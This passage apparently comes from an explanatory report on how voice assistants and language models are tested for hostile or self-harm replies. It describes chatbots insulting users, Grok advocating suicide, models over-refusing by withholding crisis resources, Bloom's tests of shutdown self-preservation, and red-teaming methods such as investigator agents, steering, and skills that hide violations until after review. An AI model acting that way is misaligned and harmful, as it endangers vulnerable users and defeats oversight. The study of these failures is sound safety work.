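Blocking a model's reply works differently because the reply was only one of many that the model could have written. Let $H$ be the set of all hostile replies to a given context, and $r$ the one that a user happened to receive. If the operator blocks $r$ and shows an error message in its place, the chance of a hostile reply becomes:

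$$P(H) - P(r)$$

If the context leads to a hostile reply once in 10,000 runs, spread evenly over a million wordings, blocking one wording prevents only one in a million of those replies. A filter that recognises hostile meaning would do far better, but the model would still generate hostile replies, and the user's safety would depend on the filter blocking them. Closing the student's chat removed one context but did not change the model's tendency in similar chats. Google said it had also acted against "similar outputs", but did not say whether it had added a filter, given the model a new instruction or trained it further.

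Tencent's January promise shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such repairs. The February insult doesn't prove that the first repair failed, since drawing a greeting is a different task from fixing code and may have involved a different model. Tencent could have tested the repair by rerunning Jianghan's request. If the original fault had appeared once in 10,000 runs, about 30,000 clean runs on the repaired system would be good evidence that the rate for that request had fallen, but almost no evidence about other requests, such as a lawyer's request for a New Year card.

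## How are scripted assistants checked before release?

A scripted reply is easy to test because it should be the same every time. The developer writes down a request and the expected reply, and a program compares the expected reply with the assistant's reply.

### Test conversations and word lists

*Hear It from a Skill Builder* (Kelvie, 2019) includes a test for an Alexa film quiz. Each line has an intent on the left and the expected reply on the right. If the player wrongly answers "David Copperfield" when asked who played Houdini, the skill should give the correct answer, Tony Curtis, and ask the next question.

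A test like this sends the intent straight to the skill, so it can't detect speech recognition errors. Kelvie's company, Bespoken, also sells end-to-end tests, in which software turns a typed request into speech, sends the audio to Alexa and converts the spoken reply back into text for comparison. After release, Bespoken can repeat the tests twice an hour and email the developer if one fails. Another Bespoken test uses a wide range of accents, phrasings and background noise to find requests that Alexa misinterprets.

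The last line of the quiz test has an asterisk in place of the expected reply, so any reply will pass. Developers need something like this when a reply includes changing content, such as a news headline or today's tide times. But the test then shows only that the skill answered, and a threat would also pass.

Some tools generate tests automatically. *Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots* (2026) describes Botium as a widely used tool that reads a chatbot's design and generates conversations to cover its possible conversation paths. Botium takes its requests from the chatbot's training phrases, so it mostly tests requests the developer already expected.

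Developers can also search every stored reply for banned words. The search works better before release than during a conversation because a person has time to read each match in context. It still misses insults made of ordinary words.

### How the paths multiply

Suppose a bedtime-story skill offers the child three choices at every turn. There are 3 possible conversations after one turn, 9 after two, and $3^n$ after $n$ turns, which is 59,049 after ten. At one minute per conversation, a tester would need 41 days without a break to speak them all aloud.

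Nobody has to check every path through a story separately, because writers usually let the branches rejoin. Suppose a ten-turn story has three possible scenes at each turn, and each scene can lead to any of the three at the next. The script then has an opening and 30 scenes, joined by 84 moves (3 from the opening and 9 between each turn and the next). A person can read those 31 short texts in an afternoon, and a program can try the 84 moves in minutes. If each reply depends only on the current scene, those checks cover everything the skill can say.

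Memory makes the job larger. If the skill remembers whether the child has met the dragon, each scene can occur in two conditions, and the replies may differ. With $b$ yes-or-no facts to remember, the number of conditions to test is up to:

$$30 \times 2^b$$

Ten such facts would give 30,720. A program could still test them all, but whoever writes it would need to know what the skill remembers. A skill might also count how often someone has opened it and change its replies on the fifth visit. The skill's author can see that in the code, but an outside tester can't know how many visits to try.

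If every reply is stored in the script, developers can check them all before release. They can't test everything users might say, but an unexpected request can only lead to one of the stored replies or to a different skill.

### Amazon's certification of outside skills

Amazon reviews each third-party skill before it appears in the Alexa store. Amazon's *Certification Requirements* lists four areas: policy, security, functionality, and voice interface and user experience.

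In the functional tests, reviewers try the example phrases from the skill's store page and invoke each intent. The voice tests check that the skill keeps listening after it asks a question, and that each intent responds suitably to different combinations of slots. Amazon's *Voice Interface and User Experience Testing for a Custom Skill* suggests that developers keep a table of every valid combination. An intent with two optional slots has three combinations with at least one filled, and an intent with six has 63.

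Security tests are meant to protect customers' data. Amazon's *Security Requirements for Alexa Skills*, for example, requires a skill's code to verify that incoming requests are meant for it. Only the policy review directly covers offensive content, and reviewers have to do much of it by talking to the skill, because the code often runs on the developer's own server.

Certification covers only third-party skills. The vandalised heartbeat passage and the penny challenge both seem to have come from Alexa's own question answering, so even a perfect review of every skill would probably not have stopped either.

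### Rule-breaking skills that passed

Researchers at Clemson University tested the review process between April 2019 and July 2020 by deliberately submitting skills that broke the rules. *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (Cheng, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) describes 234 Alexa skills and 381 "actions", Google Assistant's equivalent. Each broke one of 55 rules drawn from Amazon's and Google's policies. The researchers removed the offending content once a skill was approved, and usage data showed that no real users had been affected.

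Amazon eventually certified all 234 skills, 193 of them at the first attempt. It initially rejected the other 41, 32 over privacy policies and 9 over user interface problems. The researchers then added a counter that delayed the offending reply, for instance until after the fifth session. Thirty-eight of the rejected skills passed on the second submission and the last three passed later. Google certified 148 actions, or 39 per cent of those submitted, even though the researchers used the same method.

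Many of the broken rules covered matters unrelated to hostility, such as advertising, trademarks and requests for donations, but nine of the Alexa skills contained self-harm content or bullying. Amazon certified all nine, including five submitted as children's skills. Google certified six of ten comparable actions. Cheng and colleagues list rules against self-harm and bullying only for Google, so Amazon's reviewers may have had no specific rule to apply. Yet Amazon also certified all seven skills that broke its rule against derogatory comments and hate speech.

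One reason skills with violations passed review was that reviewers usually heard fewer than three of a skill's replies. If a skill picks at random from 20 facts and one of them is abusive, a reviewer who hears two different facts has a 10 per cent chance of catching it. This can't fully explain the failures, because some skills passed with a violation in their first reply. Reviewers were also inconsistent. A skill called Surprising Art Facts promoted hate speech and commented on the user's appearance. Amazon rejected it first because no skill may contain such material, then because a children's skill may not, and approved it the third time with the same content.

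Google's lower pass rate may make its content review look stricter than it was. For safety, the researchers began the most harmful replies with a spoken warning that the skill contained policy-violating content for testing. Google rejected some actions because they appeared to be unfinished tests. Amazon's reviewers ignored the warnings, even when the researchers repeated them in the store description.

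Some skills already in the store also broke the rules. Cheng and colleagues at Clemson examined 755 Alexa skills for children and found 31 (4 per cent) that broke a rule, mostly by asking for personal data. In the SkillBot study, Le and colleagues tested 3,434 children's skills and found 28 (0.8 per cent) that were risky because of inappropriate content or requests for personal information. Much of the gap probably arose because the Clemson team deliberately picked skills with poor ratings or with a privacy policy, which suggested that they collected data.

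Developers could change a skill's code after approval without a new review, so even a strict review could soon be out of date. Cheng and colleagues got approval for a children's skill that asked only for a first name, then changed it to ask for the full name and other personal details. *Hey Alexa, Is This Skill Safe?* (Lentzsch and colleagues, 2021) reported the same weakness.

These results describe certification as it was about six years ago. Amazon told the Clemson team that it had since added further checks.

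### Content that changes without a code change

An Alexa skill's replies can change even if nobody touches its code. *Alexa, Is Dynamic Content Safe?* (McClaran, Walker and colleagues, 2025) examines skills that draw on outside material, such as a news feed or a folder of audio files. Amazon checks a skill when the developer first submits it and when the developer submits a new version, but not when the outside material changes.

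The researchers built a skill that read out the top three articles from a blog, then replaced the articles with malicious ones without needing new approval for the skill. The same could happen to an honest developer if someone else vandalised the source.

To find out how common such material is, they collected details of 59,695 skills and kept the 10,407 that were the most reviewed in their categories. A program called D-Explorer then exchanged messages with each skill through Amazon's online simulator, using GPT-4 to detect whether Alexa had asked a question and to write a suitable answer. When a skill offered several choices, the program recorded them and tried another if it returned to the same point. It spent at most five minutes on each skill.

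The researchers report changeable content in 3,572 skills, or 34 per cent. They judged this content problematic in 797 skills, between 7 and 8 per cent of the total. Of these, 483 asked for personal information, and the others contained profanity or material unsuitable for children.

The researchers thought that comparing replies over time would be unreliable, so their program searched for words that suggest fresh information, such as references to recent events. Because it did not check whether any reply changed, a skill that reads "today's fun fact" from a fixed list could count as changeable, while one that fetches new jokes every day could be missed.

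They scored this search by hand-checking a sample of lines and calculating F1, a standard measure of accuracy:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$P$ is the share of flagged lines that really were cases, and $R$ is the share of real cases that the search flagged. The search had an F1 of 0.75. If $P$ and $R$ were equal, false alarms and misses would cancel out and 34 per cent would be about right. But F1 could also be 0.75 if the search flagged every real case and 40 per cent of its flags were wrong, which would put the true figure near 20 per cent. If it raised no false alarms but missed 40 per cent of cases, the true figure would be near 57 per cent. This range is itself rough, because the researchers scored single lines rather than whole skills.

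The tests for problematic content were weaker still. The profanity detector scored 0.5, but the sample had too few real cases for the score to mean much. The researchers read every match, so false alarms should be rare, but nobody knows how much the detector missed. The search for personal information scored 0.4 at first, mainly because it flagged too many postal codes, and 0.8 on a second sample.

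Another difficulty is that 3,195 of the 10,407 skills never opened properly. McClaran and colleagues kept them in the total because Alexa may respond to a failed request with something else. If all the problematic content came from the 7,212 skills that did open, the rate among those would be 11 per cent. But some of it evidently came from skills other than the one requested. In one case, Alexa switched from a maths tutor to a different skill, which read out a news story about a man arrested for a striptease. The researchers ran ten conversations at once, which they acknowledge could have caused some of the switching.

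The same problem affects the claim that 90 per cent of skills use at least one online storage folder that the public can read. The researchers attribute storage folders to 9,629 skills, but at least 2,417 of those skills never opened, so some of the links must have come from other skills or from the simulator. The finding that anyone could alter three folders is more reliable, because the researchers tested the permissions directly. An outsider could have replaced the audio files in those folders with abusive recordings.

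None of the study's examples encourages self-harm. The closest to hostile replies are insult jokes from travel skills, including one about the listener's mother being so poor that she chases a garbage truck with a grocery list. The study is good evidence that changeable content can get through certification and that unsuitable material reaches people who asked for something else. Its percentages are too uncertain to show how often either happens.

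### What Amazon requires now

Amazon now has separate rules for traditional skills and for add-ons, which connect outside services to Alexa+. Its *Policy Requirements for Alexa Skills*, last updated in May 2024, bans derogatory comments, unsettling content and excessive profanity. It also bans unmoderated user-written content, which would rule out a version of SimSimi without moderation. A skill that searches the web must keep to a particular source, and its answers must follow the content rules. Only Amazon-approved developers may publish custom skills for children.

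The list doesn't mention self-harm, although Amazon says that it isn't exhaustive. It does allow insult humour if the skill carries a "Mature" rating.

The rules for add-ons are more explicit. Amazon's *Policy Requirements*, updated in July 2026, prohibits content that encourages self-harm or suicide and tells developers to direct users in crisis to emergency services or a helpline. But this rule is in the section on health, medical, drug and food add-ons. Quiz and travel add-ons come under broader bans on harassment and on practical guidance for real-world harm, which might not cover a sentence that simply tells the user to die. Add-ons must not be aimed at children, and they must name the source of any factual information, which would help someone trace a bad sentence but wouldn't prevent one.

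Testing has changed less. For an add-on, Amazon's software generates a set of "golden use cases" from the developer's description of the service, and the developer can add more. Amazon's *Build Alexa+ Add-ons* requires all tests to pass before submission. Tests based on a service's intended use tend to confirm that it can, for example, book a table, but are less likely to show what happens when a restaurant review contains a threat.

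Amazon's *Certify and Publish Your MCP Add-ons* also requires developers to submit updates for certification, but it doesn't require this for changes in the data that an add-on fetches. Under the same guide, Amazon can suspend a live add-on that falls below its standards. Suspension could limit the damage from a vandalised source, but only after someone had noticed the vandalism.

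## How are language models tested before release?

Developers test a language model by having it write replies and judging them, because it has no stored replies to review in advance. Most tests for self-harm content check how the model responds to a user who is already in danger or who asks for something risky. Gemini's message to the student in Michigan followed a quiz question about grandparents, and a test made up of risky requests would not have included that question.

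### Fixed sets of questions

The simplest method is to send every model the same list of prompts. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, works this way. Its prompts cover several kinds of hazard, including suicide and self-harm, and MLCommons keeps some of them secret so that developers can't train their models to pass. A fixed list makes it easy to compare two models or two versions of the same one. But the prompts in a self-harm category already mention self-harm, so they can't show whether a model would bring it up unprompted, such as with someone who wanted help with homework.

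Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues wrote a much shorter list of 30 questions about suicide. Experts rated each question by the risk that an answer could help someone die. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots Give Users 'Inconsistent' Info on Suicide, Study Finds* (2025), the researchers put the list to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each, for a total of 9,000 replies.

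ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all avoided direct answers to the riskiest questions about suicide, which McBain called "quite reassuring" in Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?* (2025). They handled the safest questions fairly well but were inconsistent on those in between. ChatGPT and Claude were more willing than Gemini to answer questions about how lethal different methods are. Gemini often declined even to give national statistics, and ChatGPT would not suggest online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. A test that counted every refusal as safe would have given ChatGPT credit for withholding this help.

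A chatbot may also refuse a question because it reacts to a single word, such as "firearm", without understanding the rest, according to PsyPost. Testers could check for this by putting the same word in a harmless question and seeing whether the chatbot still refuses. The study used models from late 2024 and gave them one question at a time in standard wording, so it did not show how they would respond to a user who revealed their distress gradually.

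Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al. (2026) built a larger dataset for testing how models respond to people in crisis. They concluded that how reliable the responses were depended on more than a model's size or whether its weights were public, and stressed the developer's alignment and safety work. That is a good reason to test each new model instead of assuming that a bigger one will be safer.

### Human testers and clinicians

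Human red teamers talk to a model and try to make it misbehave. They can change their approach after each reply, which a fixed list doesn't allow, and they can notice faults that nobody thought to list. For example, a tester looking for bad medical advice would still report a model that insulted them halfway through a recipe. This makes people well suited to finding unprovoked hostility, but they are slow, and testers who are trying to provoke a model spend little time on ordinary requests such as recipes. Microsoft's staff tested Bing's chatbot before its release but did not anticipate the long sessions in which it became strange.

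Testing with people is especially difficult when the subject is suicide. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) present a test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. They considered having people pretend to be users in crisis but decided against it because it raises ethical questions, is expensive and doesn't scale. The test uses simulated users instead. Practising clinicians helped to design these users and the scoring rules, but they don't have to hold the conversations.

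Clinicians may also disagree with programmers about which replies are safe. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2026) compared the replies of one open model, OLMo-2-32b, with clinical guidelines. As a user gave more signs of suicide risk over several turns, the model became less likely to invite them to keep talking. A programmer might consider a brief reply that ends the conversation suitably cautious, even though it could make a person in crisis feel abandoned.

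### How VERA-MH works

VERA-MH has three steps, and language models do most of the work in the first two.

First, a model plays the user, following one of 100 personas. These are descriptions of imaginary users, including their age, isolation, recent troubles and how readily they disclose suicidal thoughts. Thirty personas are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. In early versions, the simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues therefore told the model to match each persona's way of speaking and to leave once the chatbot stopped giving good information. Many of the simulated users then left in apparent frustration, which is probably closer to how people behave.

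Second, a judge model reads the conversation and rates the chatbot in five areas: whether it noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and respected the limits of what an AI should do. The judge answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. The questions in each area start with the most serious failures. A "yes" means the chatbot failed in that way, and the judge moves to the next area. The chatbot gets the top rating only if the judge finds none of the listed failures.

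An earlier version gave the judge all the rules at once and asked for the ratings, but the researchers could not tell why the judge gave a particular rating. With separate questions, a developer can see which failure lowered the model's rating.

Third, the program adds up the ratings. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations of up to 30 turns with each persona. They leave the result as a table of 20 percentages, four for each of the five subjects, which makes models harder to rank but preserves more information. In May 2026 they estimated that a full test of one provider's model cost about $220, so a developer could afford to repeat it for every new version.

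A chatbot that encouraged a suicidal user to act should do badly on this test, but the test isn't suited to finding other kinds of sudden hostile reply. If the judge finds no sign of suicide risk in a conversation, it marks all five subjects as not relevant and stops, so an insult to one of the ten users at no risk would not affect the result.

The 100 personas are also public, so a developer could train a model to do well with them, although it couldn't train on the exact test because each run creates new conversations. The test is only in English, and most of the personas reflect life in the United States.

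### Fifty thousand simulated conversations

Transluce used the same general approach on a much larger scale in a study published on 31 August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 users in crisis and 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026 by developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Transluce then used judge models to check the conversations for 14 kinds of behaviour, which it had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Seven of these have well-understood effects on people in crisis. The other seven are less clear-cut, and Transluce identified them during the study.

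Newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users with human support more often than older models did. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

Models still did badly when users presented their situation as a practical task. They often helped write fiction about suicide even when details suggested that the users were writing about themselves. In a few cases they helped with farewell notes. "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task," Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, says in Axios' *Study*. Although users asked for these replies, they may be just as dangerous as unprovoked hostile ones.

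Axios also reports that replies increasingly mixed helpful and harmful behaviour. A model might urge the user to seek support and then supply the story or the note. The *WeirdChat* reply to the seriously ill user mixed the two in a similar way. A judge asked only whether a reply offered help would pass such a reply. Asking the judge about each behaviour separately avoids this mistake.

Models have improved, but other research described in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) found that chatbots frequently failed to direct users to resources, although they were good at spotting distress.

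Explicit encouragement also still occurs. In April 2026, researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London published tests of five leading models with a simulated user who showed signs of psychosis. IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* reports that Grok advocated the user's suicide, while Claude urged the user to log off. This doesn't necessarily contradict Transluce's result, because a behaviour that is very rare across thousands of conversations can still appear in long, delusional ones, and the two studies may have tested different versions of Grok.

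Most outside researchers test models through programming interfaces, while the public uses apps that may add other safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare the two. Apart from showing banners with crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer. Tests through the programming interface therefore provide useful evidence about the apps, though Transluce couldn't check this for older models that were no longer available in them.

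### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves. Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users more realistic. Without this kind of information, it is hard to know what a realistic conversation would look like. Clinicians have rated the realism of VERA-MH's conversations, but Belli and colleagues advise caution about those ratings, because clinicians know how people talk in therapy and people are usually much more direct with a chatbot.

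Simulated patients also tend to be too typical. *The Average Patient* (2026) had language models answer psychiatric questionnaires in character and compared the results with surveys of real people. On a nine-question depression form, a simulated patient called Noah reported an average of 4.7 symptoms and said each had bothered him on "several days", the mildest option. Real people with similar total scores reported 3.6 symptoms, and about a fifth of those had bothered them more often than that. Real people's answers were 2.1 to 3.8 times as varied as those GPT-4o gave when playing the patients, depending on the questionnaire and how the researchers described the patient.

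Tests with simulated patients can miss rare failures because it may take an unusual user to trigger an unusual reply. Someone with one severe symptom and no others may write messages that a simulated patient with five mild symptoms would never produce. Running more conversations with the same kind of simulated patient would not solve this problem.

### Investigator agents

The Transluce study averaged about 650 conversations per model variant. That is enough to compare common behaviours, but would probably miss a reply that appears once in 10,000 conversations. Researchers look for such rare replies by training a second model, called an investigator agent, to search for the prompts that cause them.

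Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, start with the behaviour and work backwards to the prompt. If $y$ is an unwanted reply and $x$ is a prompt, the agent should favour prompts according to this rule:

$$P(x \mid y) \propto P(y \mid x)\,P(x)$$

$P(y \mid x)$ is the chance that the model under test gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $P(x)$ measures how natural the prompt is. Without $P(x)$, the agent might settle on gibberish that no user would type. The researchers first train the agent to guess which prompt led to a given reply, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for prompts that make the unwanted reply more likely.

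Later in 2025, Transluce developed a version that needs only a plain-language description of the behaviour, such as encouraging a user to self-harm. In a talk about the work, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann explains why reinforcement learning is difficult here. If the model misbehaves once in a million replies, nearly every prompt the agent tries will score zero, so the scores don't show the agent which prompts came close.

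### The propensity bound

Transluce samples replies from another model that easily produces the unwanted behaviour, then calculates how likely the model under test is to write the same words. The model under test doesn't have to generate the replies itself, because a language model assigns a probability to any text.

The simplest version of the calculation assumes that each reply either shows the behaviour or doesn't, and that the second model writes only replies that do. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model under test gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $q(y \mid x)$ be the second model's probability for the same reply. If $P(H)$ is the total chance of an unwanted reply from the model under test, then:

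$$\log P(H) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}$ means an average over replies that the second model writes. The right-hand side is never larger than the left, so calculating it gives a lower bound on the left.

Suppose a prompt has only four possible hostile replies, and the second model writes each a quarter of the time. The model under test would write them with probabilities of 8, 4, 2 and 1 in 10 million, so its true chance of a hostile reply is 1.5 in a million. The formula gives a minimum of about 1.1 in a million. A tester who only sampled replies would usually need hundreds of thousands of attempts to see a hostile one.

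Averaging the ratio $p/q$ without the logarithms would give exactly 1.5 in a million here. But real replies have far more possible wordings, and a few of them can have enormous ratios, so the plain average may vary widely from one sample to the next. The logarithms make the estimate steadier but too low. The agent then gets a useful score for every prompt. If rewording a prompt raises the estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, the agent can tell that the change helped, even though the model has not yet misbehaved.

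Transluce calls its measure the propensity bound, and 3Blue1Brown describes it as a lower bound on both how often and how much a model's replies fit a description. A reply that only hints at self-harm can therefore count for less than one that urges it.

A high bound shows that the prompt is dangerous. A low one is less informative, since the second model might have written hostile replies unlike those the tested model would give. If the tested model tends to be cruel in short, cold sentences and the second model writes only long rants, the bound will be too low. So the method can show that a problem exists but can't rule one out. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) notes that Transluce's method also needs access to the model's internal workings. That rules out most commercial models unless the developer cooperates.

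Investigator agents come closer than most methods to testing for unprovoked hostility, because the messages they find can be quite ordinary. Researchers could also give the agents a description of threats or insults instead of self-harm. But Schwettmann points out that finding messages that trigger a behavior doesn't show how likely it is in the real world. To estimate that, developers need data from real users or realistic simulated users.

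### Exaggerating what training changed

A developer can also make rare replies more common during a test. Goodfire, an AI research company, cites Gemini's message to the student as the kind of failure it wants to find before release. Its method, model diff amplification, compares a model's token scores before and after post-training, then exaggerates the difference.

Suppose a hostile opening scored 12 below a polite one before extra training and 9 below it afterwards. At a temperature of 1, the hostile opening still appears only about once in 8,000 replies, so a short test would probably miss the change. If the tester adds the same change of 3 twice more, the gap shrinks to 3, and the hostile opening appears in about 5 per cent of replies. Its frequency in this exaggerated model is a poor guide to its frequency in the real one, but the developer can use it to detect that the training had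 an unwanted effect. The method can't detect hostility that the training left unchanged, because there is no difference to exaggerate.

### From 51 to 100 per cent

*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) extends Bloom, an automated testing tool that Anthropic released. Bloom needs only a short description of a behaviour. A language model called the auditor analyses what the behaviour involves, generates scenarios in which it might occur and holds conversations with the model under test. It then scores each conversation from 0 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears.

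The researchers added a step in which the auditor revises its approach after seeing which earlier conversations scored highest. They also added steering, in which the software favours words that are plausible both in the tested model's normal replies and in those it would write if told to misbehave. The steering doesn't change the model's weights, and it excludes words the model would normally be very unlikely to produce.

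One test used Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, in 100 scenarios with three turns each. The average score for encouraging self-harm was 23.5 per cent when Bloom held one conversation per scenario, and 51 per cent when Bloom had eight attempts at each scenario and kept a high-scoring one. With a similar amount of computing time, steering alone raised the score to 99.5 per cent, and steering combined with the revised approach raised it to 100 per cent.

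These percentages are averages of the auditor's ratings, so Qwen's score of 51 per cent is not the share of its replies that encouraged self-harm. If all of 100 conversations were rated about 5, the score would be nearly the same as if 51 had the worst possible rating and 49 had the best. Anthropic avoids this ambiguity in its Bloom results by reporting the share of conversations that score at least 7.

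Keeping only the worst of several attempts also raises the figure, even if the model is unchanged. For example, a model that scores 10 in one conversation out of ten and 1 in the others would average 1.9, or 19 per cent. If a tester holds eight conversations in each scenario and keeps only the highest score, the chance that at least one scores 10 is 57 per cent, and the average of the highest scores is 61 per cent. A user who has one conversation still faces a one-in-ten risk of getting the response that scores 10.

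Steering moves the figure even further from normal use. To check that the steered replies were not strange, Skapars and Manino measured the probability the normal model assigned to each token. The average was 54.4 per cent with steering alone and 51.1 per cent in the eight-attempt baseline, so the steered text was at least as natural by this measure. But a reply can be very rare even if every word in it is natural. If a hostile reply depended on ten choices, and the normal model took the hostile option 30 per cent of the time at each one, it would make all ten only about six times in a million.

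The researchers also tested a harmless behaviour, bringing up goblins in unrelated conversations, which ChatGPT once had a habit of doing. With steering, a small Llama model compared a chemical reaction in cooking to the social life of a goblin tribe. This does not show that people who use the model for recipes should expect goblins. Similarly, a score of 100 per cent for self-harm does not by itself show that users should expect self-harm content.

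Qwen can write such encouragement in fluent language without being directly asked, since the auditor gives lower scores when its own messages tell the model to misbehave. A developer can study the conversations or use them to train the model not to respond that way. Across four small models and eight behaviours, the method found more of the unwanted behaviour than the baseline in 30 of 32 comparisons.

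*Chunky Post-Training* argues that methods that start from a set of scenarios and refine them may not explore very broadly. If an auditor doesn't identify a quiz about ageing as a possible trigger for threats, it won't test one. Skapars and Manino mention "unprovoked-insults" as a description that Bloom could accept, but they did not include insults among the eight behaviours they measured.

### What developers choose to measure

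Developers often report safety results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. To interpret these results, readers need to know which prompts the developer used, how long the conversations were, how many times it ran each prompt, and whether output filters were on. Suppose a developer reports acceptable replies to 99 per cent of self-harm prompts. The model may do much better with ordinary users if the prompts were deliberately difficult, but worse in long conversations if each test was a single question. The figure also would not measure how often the model insults users who ask harmless questions.

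When Anthropic released Bloom, it published results for 16 leading models on four behaviours: supporting a user's delusions, carrying out sabotage on instruction, protecting themselves from shutdown and favouring themselves in comparisons. None of these is unprovoked abuse, so a user could learn little about the risk of a hostile reply from good results on all four. The choice of behaviours is understandable, because sabotage by a capable model could do far more damage than an insult.

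OpenAI has moved towards testing models on more ordinary conversations. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a set of tests that the company developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. OpenAI argues that most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies and used broad criteria set in advance, which left everyday stress and difficult relationships largely unexamined. A wider range of conversations gives a model more chances to respond badly to someone who isn't in crisis. But the tests mainly measure how helpful and safe a model's support is, and a model can give good emotional support and still, on rare occasions, insult people.

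A direct test would use ordinary requests and have a judge check the responses specifically for insults, threats and encouragement of self-harm. A similar test worked at OpenAI, where innocent questions exposed the hostility of the unusually obedient internal version of GPT-4o. Its faults were common enough to show up in a small test. They should be much rarer in a model ready for release, so the judge would have to be far more accurate.

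### When the judge is wrong

No human staff could read all the replies in a large test, so nearly all these methods rely on judge models. Researchers check a judge by having people rate some of the same conversations. Raw agreement can be misleading, because two judges who call almost everything safe will agree most of the time whatever they read. Researchers therefore often correct for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

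Here $p_o$ is how often two judges agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If the judges would agree 40 per cent of the time by chance, a value of 0.77 means they actually agree 86 per cent of the time.

Belli and colleagues report a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 between clinicians who rated VERA-MH conversations, and at least 0.77 between clinicians and judge models. Different judge models agreed with one another at 0.78. This is good evidence that a judge model can replace a clinician in rating these conversations. It doesn't show that either is always right, or that the same judge model can recognise an insult in a conversation about homework.

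Even an accurate judge can give a misleading count when the fault is rare. If one reply in 10,000 is hostile, a million replies will include 100 hostile ones. A judge that catches 90 per cent of hostile replies but also flags 1 per cent of harmless ones would flag 90 hostile replies and 9,999 harmless ones. Fewer than 1 per cent of the flagged replies would be hostile, and a developer who assumed they all were would think the problem was about 100 times as common as it is.

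Searches make false alarms more common because they keep whatever scores highest. If a judge wrongly gives a high score to 5 per cent of harmless conversations, the chance of at least one such mistake in eight attempts is 34 per cent. An automated search may also learn to produce text that the judge wrongly scores highly, as happened with the first self-harm questions in *WeirdChat*.

A second judge can help if it makes different mistakes. In the example with a million replies, a second judge that was equally accurate but made independent errors would keep 81 of the hostile replies among the 10,089 flagged, and only about 100 of the harmless ones. A person could read that many in an afternoon. But two language models trained on similar text may misread the same sarcastic remark. Skapars and Manino found almost perfect agreement between the scores of Gemma and Claude, which could mean that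 both were accurate or that they shared some of the same errors. People would have to read a sample of the conversations, including some that neither model flagged, to find out which.

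## Why can a system pass its tests and still fail in use?

A scripted assistant often fails after passing its tests because someone has changed a page or file that it reads out. A language model can fail even if nothing changes, because the public sends a popular product far more requests in a day than its developer could try beforehand, and many of them differ from the ones in the tests.

### What a clean test can rule out

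Suppose a developer collects 100,000 test replies and finds nothing hostile. If each reply independently has a probability $p$ of being hostile, the chance of a clean result from $n$ replies is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5 per cent of the time follows in two lines:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

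For 100,000 clean replies, this upper limit is 3 in 100,000. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. At 100 million replies a day, a rate of 3 in 100,000 would mean 3,000 hostile replies a day. To lower the limit to one a day, the developer would need 300 million clean test replies, as many as the product sends in three days.

Drug safety experts call this the rule of three and apply it to side effects that never occurred in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before they trust a count of zero. A count of zero from a judge model needs the same check, because if the model misses half of all hostile replies, the limit doubles to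 6 in 100,000.

The rule also assumes that the test replies are independent and resemble the ones users will get. A developer might collect 100,000 replies by sending 1,000 prompts 100 times each. If one in every 500 prompts from users always produced a hostile reply, there would be a 14 per cent chance that the 1,000 test prompts included none of them. The developer would then see no hostile replies, although the true rate was 67 times the limit calculated from the rule.

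Testing many prompts only once each can miss harmful answers that a model rarely gives. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models. When the software always chose the most likely token, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request at a temperature of 1, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

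Some of those could be mistakes by the judge model. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63 per cent of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer. But the same judge flagged at least one answer to only 17.9 per cent of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. False alarms therefore can't explain most of the Llama result, unless the judge was much worse at judging Llama's answers.

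### Forecasting the worst question

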